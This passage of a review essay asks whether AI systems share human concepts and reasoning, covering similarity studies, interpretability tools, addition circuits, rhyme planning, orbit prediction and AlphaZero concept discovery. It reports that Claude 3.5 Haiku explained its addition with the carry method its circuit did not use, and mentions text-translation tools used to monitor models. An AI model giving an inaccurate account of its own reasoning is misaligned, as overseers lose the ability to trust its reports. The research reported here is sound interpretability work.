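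Part of the difference may come from the task, which doesn't specify what kind of similarity counts. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version that does, asking people for the pair most alike in appearance, the pair most alike in concept, or the pair they would most likely find together. A vision network isn't told which kind to use, so it is a little unfair to count an answer based on appearance as a mistake.

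A more serious problem appeared when researchers varied how different the three objects were. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected human answers for three sorts of triplet and compared them with the answers of several vision networks:

| Triplet | Networks' agreement with people | Same networks after training on human-like judgements | Agreement among people |
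|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different kinds of thing | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Triplets that test a category's boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The vision networks were good at finding the boundaries between categories. They were much worse at grouping those categories into broader ones, and the weakest network did barely better than chance. One of them placed lizards near some plants and fruits, because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Google's multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks.

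The extra training used a "teacher" network, fitted to human answers on THINGS, to label a large number of new triplets. After this training, the networks were more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons at classifying photographs when given only one labelled example of each class. This is good evidence that the three requirements for sharing a concept are connected, since improving how the networks grouped things also improved how they extended a category to new cases. But the improvement came from human judgements, and ordinary training hadn't led the networks to the human hierarchy.

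### Asking language models

Language models can answer the odd-one-out question in words. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the 4.7 million triplets to GPT-3.5 as descriptions of the objects and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

The team extracted 66 dimensions from each model's answers, the same number that earlier work had found in people. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and models all had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. The models lacked several human dimensions, including red, white, black and tubular, but divided kinds of objects more finely. GPT-3.5, for instance, separated frozen treats from hot drinks, and wild animals from livestock. People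 also drew on more dimensions at once. Explaining nearly all of their choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

This is a lot of agreement, and more than vision networks alone achieved. GPT-3.5's agreement is less surprising than it sounds, though, because the descriptions came from WordNet, Google and Wikipedia. A dictionary definition usually begins by naming the broader category a thing belongs to, so GPT-3.5 received much of the human grouping along with the question.

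Du and colleagues also compared models' answers with their representations. For Qwen2-VL, a model that takes pictures and text, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with the human ones at 0.70, while the distances between its representations of the pictures correlated with them at only 0.42. Those representations came from the part of the model that processes images, so its language part may explain the difference. For Llama 3.1, which only reads text, answers and representations matched the human similarities about equally well (0.51 and 0.49), but they correlated with each other at only 0.55. How human-like a model's concepts seem can therefore depend on whether researchers examine its answers or its representations.

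Other studies find that language models do best with what people learn from language. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgements have much the same structure for vision as for language, and that models built on large language models predicted that structure best. But in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compared about 4,442 word concepts, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that language models failed to recover the features that depend on the senses and on movement. Adding pictures may not be enough to recover them. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o, which can process images, gave the same answer as people on 47 per cent of odd-one-out choices about materials, where chance is 33 per cent.

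### Robins and penguins

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a typical bird and a penguin is not, and these differences affect what people infer. If you tell someone only that an animal is a bird, they will probably expect it to fly.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They sorted each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories and measured how well the clusters matched those categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers.

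The models matched people less closely on typicality. If a model represents typicality as people do, its vector for "bird" should be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". Shani and colleagues correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings, and for most models the correlation was below 0.2.

Word2Vec and GloVe, static word vectors from 2013 and 2014, agreed with people on categories about as well as much newer language models did. Information about which words tend to appear near each other therefore seems to be nearly enough to sort birds from furniture.

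The weak result for typicality is harder to interpret. The distance between the vectors for two isolated words is a crude measure of what a model associates with them, and Du's results suggest that asking the models might have given a different answer. But the researchers also tried vectors from deeper layers, with each word placed in a prompt, and the layers that best separated categories fitted typicality even worse. They could not test models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their vectors are not public.

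Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that language models compress their categories more than people do and lose nuance as a result. They compare groupings by adding two costs:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + average squared distance of an item from the centre of its cluster

The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. For 32 items in four clusters of eight, it is log₂ 32 − log₂ 8 = 2 bits. The models' clusters always had a lower *L* than the human categories, but the comparison strongly favoured the models. The researchers made the clusters with *k*-means, which searches for groups whose members lie close to the centre, and such groups make the second term small. People did not choose their categories to be compact in a language model's vector space. The models' clusters would therefore probably have had a lower *L* even if the models organised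 their concepts much as people do.

Few studies test inference directly. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* comes closer than most because it compares language models with knowledge bases such as WikiData, which record facts about things and how they are related. It reports that the way the models organise concepts is strikingly similar to the way these knowledge bases do.

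Researchers can also check whether a concept stays the same from one task to the next. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived similarities between objects from lists of their features, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. People's answers gave much the same structure each time. The language model's feature lists and odd-one-out choices each captured between 69 and 89 per cent of the variance in the human data, but its structures were less consistent with one another than people's were. If a model used a single concept of a tiger both to list its features and to choose which animals to pair with it, we would expect the two to agree. Newer models may well be more consistent.

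### Dogs, and foxes at night

Suppose a state inside a network becomes active when the network processes a picture of a dog, and occasionally when it processes a picture of a fox at night. If a state means whatever makes it active, this one means "dog or fox at night", and responding to the foxes is not an error. Yet it seems natural to say that the state means "dog" and sometimes responds to foxes by mistake. The correlations are the same under both interpretations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

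For example, the "animal" dimension of VGG-16 could stand for animals and misclassify cages, or it could stand for a visual property that animals, cages and mesh share.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for the hypothesis consists of similarity scores, which can show that two networks organise their inputs alike but not what any state in either network stands for, or when it is mistaken. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence would also fit the more modest claim that learning from a lot of data leads models to organise information in similar, useful ways. They add that Gröger's calibration results make this a practical worry, but Shi and colleagues have since weakened that support by showing how much the results depend on the calibration method.

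The traditional solution is to ask what a state is for. According to *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function from its history. The detector that makes a frog snap at flies evolved because eating flies kept frogs alive. Its function is therefore to indicate flies, and it makes an error when it responds to a pebble. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to AI. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps useful traits, so the states of a trained network can have functions too.

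Fodor replied that functions don't settle the meaning either, an objection that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also discusses. Catching flies and catching small dark moving things kept frogs alive equally well, because nearly all the small dark moving things around them were flies. A classifier raises the same difficulty. If every husky in its training photographs stood on snow, detecting huskies and detecting huskies on snow would have reduced its error equally.

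Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning and feedback can give a state its function. What the state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Finding out what it represents would then require tracing how later parts of the network use it, which similarity scores don't do.

Anyone who only wants to know whether AI is alien can give a simpler reply to the disjunction problem. The problem applies to people too, since a horse in poor light can make someone think of a dog, and we don't need to solve it to compare a person with a network. We can test both on cases that separate the possible meanings, such as foxes at night, empty cages and huskies on grass. If they still group the cases alike and draw the same conclusions, it hardly matters that philosophers can't agree on what either represents. This is a good reply, but it relies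 entirely on unusual cases, where adversarial examples show that vision networks can differ sharply from people.

### Features that people can read

Researchers can also look for concepts inside a language model instead of comparing answers. One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly. If those texts are all about weddings, the researchers label the pattern "weddings".

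Newer tools turn a model's activity directly into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens (2026) produces a list of words for the activity in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps the model uses in its reasoning. Some of the activity does translate into human thinking, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that even a perfect reading of a language model's matrices would reveal nothing that translates well.

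Individual neurons may also be readable. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in autumn 2026 that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, and that most neurons responded in a single kind of context for a single reason. Goodfire also had a program write explanations of when neurons fire, which predicted the neurons' behaviour. Such predictions test how a feature extends to further cases. In a response titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) found it reasonable to expect that some of this work carries over to the leading companies' models, but pointed out that outsiders cannot check because the models' designs are secret.

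All of this work has a selection effect. Researchers label a pattern that activates on texts about weddings, and may include it in a paper, but they leave out patterns that activate on texts with no obvious theme. Tools that produce words have the effect built in, because every result is a human word, and the improved lens also filters out words that seem spurious. The published features are therefore a biased sample, and weak evidence of how many of a model's features people would recognise.

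A recognisable label can also be wrong. Mahner and colleagues checked VGG-16's dimensions with standard methods, such as marking which parts of a photograph affect a dimension and generating new images that score highly on it. The results seemed to confirm the labels. They found the cages and mesh only when they looked for photographs on which the network and people disagreed.

Some labels may not describe anything a network has learned. In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. They found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with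 random weights, which have learned nothing. A readable feature is therefore good evidence of a concept only if the same method doesn't find equally readable features in a random network. Du and colleagues checked this and found that the dimensions they extracted from random representations had no recognisable meaning.

Readable features also leave much of a model unexplained. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) gives a rough estimate of how much, based on the tools of that year. When a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activity at one layer of a language model, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The missing part could consist of ordinary human concepts that the autoencoder failed to find, so the estimate doesn't show that this part is alien.

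Researchers have since become less ambitious about explaining the rest. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Anthropic's team did the same in December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components, and it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools to monitor its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools have the same drawback as the lens when used to study shared concepts. Because they can only produce human language, they will describe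 an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar words, and a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

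## From shared concepts to shared reasoning and planning

Two people who understand numbers can add 36 and 59 in different ways. One writes the numbers in columns and carries a 1. The other adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1. They share the concepts and get the same answer, so you would have to see their steps to know that they reason differently.

The neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The *computational* level is what the system works out, such as a sum. The *algorithmic* level is the representations and steps it uses. The *implementation* level is the physical machinery. Brains and computer chips will never match at the implementation level, and matching answers are too weak a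 test of shared reasoning, so it is more useful to compare their algorithms. Addition is a good test case because researchers have traced it step by step in several networks.

### Adding on a clock face

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. This is *modular addition*, in which totals wrap around, here after 12. You can do it by rotation, with each hour as 30°. 10 o'clock is at 300°, and three hours is a turn of 90°. They add to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

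Small networks trained on modular addition also arrange the numbers in circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks can use such a circle in two ways. In a circle of *p* numbers, the number *t* has coordinates (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* is 360°/*p* on an ordinary clock face.

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it needs a rule from trigonometry:

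cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

A similar rule gives the sine. Both rules multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this multiplication with *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions in its input.

The *pizza* algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. On the clock, 6 and 7 also add up to 1. Their midpoint lies at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 1 o'clock again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

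This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer *c* show the same weakness:

- Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The clock and pizza scores are both highest for the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks as *a* and *b* move apart around the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart in networks that added numbers up to a limit of 59. When they isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores did not depend on the distance between *a* and *b* in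 this way.

The networks made up for the weakness by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. The pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

If Zhong and colleagues were right, two networks can place numbers on the same kind of circle and then reason about them differently.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is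 10.

The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up like this, but a network can do something similar. On one of the circles in Zhong's pizza network, each number sits 17/59 of a turn after the previous one. Seven steps make almost exactly two full turns, so numbers that differ by 7 land in nearly the same place. When *a* and *b* are equal, the right answer scores 1 on this circle and an answer 7 too high scores 0.99. Two other circles, with steps of 3/59 and 44/59 of a turn, separate the two answers, bringing the totals over all three circles to 3 for the right answer and 0.56 for the wrong one. Each circle narrows the answer down to a loose group, much as each remainder does.

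*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, re-examined the networks that Zhong's group had published. The supposed clock network formed the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. The team concludes that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

McCracken and colleagues propose an algorithm specific enough to test. This matters because any networks that add correctly will seem to agree if they are described abstractly enough. They predict that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of *p*, and they found this growth in clocks, pizzas and networks with no attention. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, were an exception and used every possible circle.

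This is some of the best evidence that separately trained networks reason alike, but it doesn't show that they reason like people. To work out the time three hours after 10, most people count forward from 10, or add 3 to get 13 and subtract 12. Some may picture the hand turning, but nobody checks the answer on several clocks with the numbers in different orders, as the networks do.

### How language models add

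Language models also use circles to represent numbers, even though they learn from ordinary text and not just from sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on circles. They propose that the models add by the clock algorithm.

But similar patterns don't guarantee similar contents. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they tested. The same patterns appeared in static word vectors and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several networks on the same data. A number's last digit was easy to read from the transformer's vectors, with a score of 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It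 was impossible to read from the vectors of an LSTM, an older design, even though the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit were so scattered that they overlapped with the vectors for other last digits.

The most detailed account of addition in a commercial model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, by building a copy of it out of readable features and tracing which features influenced which. They then changed features in the original model to check that the effects were as expected. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

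- An approximate path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- A last-digit path uses a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

Most people have also memorised the one-digit addition table, and many can estimate a sum. But the schoolbook method carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and the circuit has no such step. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, although it had used the same circuit as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add through a different process from the one by which it learned to explain addition, which was by imitating explanations in its training data. A model's human-sounding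 explanation is therefore poor evidence of human-like reasoning. The mismatch alone is not a sign of an alien mind, though, because people also misreport how they reach their answers.

The model uses the last-digit path in different contexts. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in academic citations. When the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. People also use the same arithmetic for different tasks, such as adding up a bill or working out someone's age.

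Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are cases where it succeeded. Claude also answered 36 + 59 without writing out its working. A model that does write it out can follow the schoolbook method on the page, whatever it does internally.

Errors also provide clues about the algorithm. A language model writes the leftmost digits of a sum first, so it must anticipate any carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they tested look only one digit ahead and fail when that is not enough. In 147 + 255, for example, the hundreds digit depends on the ones digits, because 4 + 5 makes 9 in the tens column and the carry from 7 + 5 raises it to 10. Someone who starts from the right-hand column doesn't need to look ahead.

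### When the circle goes unused

Months also form a circle inside language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, rotates around this circle to find the month six months after August. It found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February.

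The researchers tested this by copying the relevant part of the model's activity from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce the number 14. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the model got a month wrong, it had often found the correct sum but failed to convert it into a month.

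The model does arrange the months in a circle, but its algorithm isn't the one researchers could reasonably have guessed from that arrangement. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 and subtracts 12, as plenty of people would.

Claude also appears to combine simple facts much as people do. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that it did combine two facts, although it also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

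Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for shared reasoning on a larger scale, using 800 problems and 16 language models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell whether the model would get the answer right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. On science questions and questions about common misconceptions, the models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. In mathematics, they were more alike on problems that most got right. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so the models that succeed must do it similarly.

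The paper's conclusion that models share ways of processing inputs but not ways of reasoning is stronger than its scores support. Untrained models with random weights had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which means that much of the agreement in the early layers doesn't come from learning. The later layers prepare the output, and each family of models has its own vocabulary of word pieces, so those layers could differ even if the reasoning before them were the same.

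### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can also make excellent predictions without the reasoning we would use to explain them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by simulating ten million sequences of planetary motion using Newton's laws and training a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions.

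According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. If the transformer already relied on something like this law, it should learn to report the forces from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained it on some of the true forces, and it predicted the rest badly. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and in another to cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

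Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. Their top choice of move was legal at least about 90 per cent of the time. But when researchers trained one of these networks to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong while getting the set of legal moves right. It had apparently kept only as much information about the board as its original task required.

Humans can also predict orbits well without knowing a law of force. Johannes Kepler did so very accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained the orbits. The orbit model is much less humanlike in using a different law of gravity for each group of solar systems.

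*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances well enough to find a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

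When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. The reason is visible in the approximate formula for a planet's next position **r** after a short time Δ*t*:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

The acceleration **a** comes from gravity, and the other terms are the last two positions. A model given only these positions has to compute the acceleration, whereas a model given a long record can fit a curve to the whole orbit and extend it.

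So the same kind of network can learn either of two human theories from the same kind of data, depending on how much of the past it is given. This fits Kulveit's view that learners converge when they share constraints. It also makes convergence on human reasoning seem more fragile than we would expect from the accuracy of the predictions.

### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious imitation of human reasoning is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present as a foundation model of human cognition. They further trained a Llama language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely new tasks.

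Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that if we looked only at outputs, we would count a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent.

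Two people can make the same choice between bets for different reasons. One multiplies each prize by its probability and picks the bet with the highest result, while the other just picks the bigger prize. Offered a 50 per cent chance of £100 or a 50 per cent chance of £60, both take the first. Offered a 10 per cent chance of £200 or an 80 per cent chance of £50, the first person takes the £50 bet and the second takes the £200 bet. Researchers who used only pairs like the first could not tell the two methods apart, however many choices they recorded.

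Centaur's success on new tasks is a partial answer, because a model that had learned only the surface patterns of old experiments should do badly on new ones. Centaur also has a mechanism, in its weights, which may or may not resemble ours even though its makers don't describe it. To find out, researchers would have to trace Centaur's steps, as they have done for addition, and compare them with evidence about the steps people take.

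Even a positive result would be weak evidence of convergence. Centaur started from a model that had learned from human text and then learned from human choices, so any resemblance could be imitation. A model can also imitate human choices without copying the process behind them, just as the linear networks discussed earlier produce identical outputs from different internal representations.

### Planning a rhyme

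A language model produces one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but it could still plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways of writing a rhyming couplet. An improviser writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme at the end, while a planner chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line leading up to "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other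 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning strictly, with two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word so that it fits. Being able to read a future word from a model's activity isn't enough to meet either condition, because output can be predictable without being planned, as with a program that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

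The researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct because the word after it should be "accountant". The largest model usually got this right, but did worse when the researchers switched off its features for "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". Medium-sized models often failed but had some of the same features, and strengthening these improved their answers.

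The couplets were harder for Qwen. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the second line's rhyme, which shows forward planning. But the new second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

Other studies broadly agree that planning grows with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the coming rhyme concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but at the line break only in larger models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found weak planning even in the smallest models it tested.

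Some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also adapt their representations to a planning problem. In Mystery BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the actions have misleading names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that as several models worked on the puzzle, their representations of each action became more like the average of that action's representations under many different names. The models seem to have come to represent each action by what it does in the puzzle.

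Claude planned its couplet in some of the ways a human poet might. It chose a rhyming word before writing the line, kept more than one candidate available, and adjusted the line to suit the rhyme. But the goal was a single word less than ten words away, and Lindsey's team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. People also imagine how a plan might go wrong, compare it with alternatives and revise it when circumstances change. The rhyming experiments don't test whether models do any of this internally. Programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go do compare alternatives, but through a search procedure that their designers built in.

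It is also unclear whether language models have a general ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and for couplets, and they suspect that models learn to plan case by case, wherever it reduces their errors most. They offer a reason why ordinary training might discourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where "an" was needed, its next prediction is based on the correct word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own outputs and is rewarded for the result, should create more pressure to plan. Most of the circuit evidence comes from small or older models, so it may understate how far ahead today's strongest models plan, and it can't show whether they plan as people would.

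## Concepts that AI systems have and humans lack

Most comparisons so far use human data, such as brain recordings or similarity judgements, to check whether an AI system has something that matches. They can't reveal a concept that only the AI system has.

A brain score measures how well a model's activity predicts brain recordings, but not how well the recordings predict the model's activity. Suppose a model has 100 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and human brains represent only 60 of them. A regression that predicts the recordings from the model's activity gives the other 40 a weight of zero. If the recordings have no noise, the score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the model had 940 dimensions that brains don't represent instead of 40.

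The reverse regression would predict the model's dimensions from the brain's. It would get 60 of them exactly right and explain none of the variance in the rest:

| The model's private dimensions | Brain predicted from model | Model predicted from brain (average over dimensions) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 940 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 40, with a tenth of the variance | 1 | 0.60 | 0.997 |

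CKA is symmetric, so it falls when either system has dimensions that the other lacks, but it hardly changes if those dimensions account for little of the variance. Lampinen's experiments showed that a feature can account for little variance and still matter to what a network does.

In practice, the reverse regression would be hard to interpret. Linear predictions from Brain-Score's 168 electrodes can cover at most 168 dimensions, however many the monkey's brain has. A low score might mean that the brain lacks the model's dimensions or that the electrodes missed them. A high score would be more informative, because it would limit how much the model could have that the brain lacks.

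Even a perfect reverse regression would miss any dimension that doesn't vary among the test items. The THINGS photographs, for example, show only objects that people have found worth naming. If a model has a dimension for something people have never noticed, all of these objects may have the same value on it, in which case no similarity score could detect it. To find such concepts, researchers have to look at cases that people didn't choose.

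### Clearer, then stranger

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a conjecture by Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, about when AI systems will have concepts that humans lack. Hubinger warns that the post is an interpretation of Olah's views. On this view, the simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected models to become harder to understand again around human level, as they moved on to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

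If this is right, the convergence that researchers find in models below human level is weak evidence about models above it. But the evidence for the curve was thin. The rising part was based on comparisons between image classifiers, and the falling part was a guess. Linsley's group found that brain scores drop among the most accurate classifiers, which fits the curve, but a brain score doesn't measure how clear a concept is.

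The curve also places all concepts on a single line, with human ones in the middle. But a system might reach human-level performance without using human concepts, or be far ahead of people in one respect and behind them in another. Board games are a good test because programs surpassed the best human players years ago.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could still predict many human chess concepts from its network's activity. This is unusually good evidence of convergence, because AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. But the regression tested only for concepts that people already had, so it could not find any that humans lack.

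*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps with new positions. It represents each concept as a direction *v* in the activity of one layer of the network. The search had four steps.

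1. *Find hard positions.* They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something AlphaZero learned late.
2. *Find a direction.* AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with several that it rated lower, and looked for the sparsest direction (roughly, the one using the fewest units) that satisfied *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred and the inferior continuation. The direction then stands for something that the preferred plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids.
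3. *Check that it can be taught.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. *Check that it is new.* They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

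Of every thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

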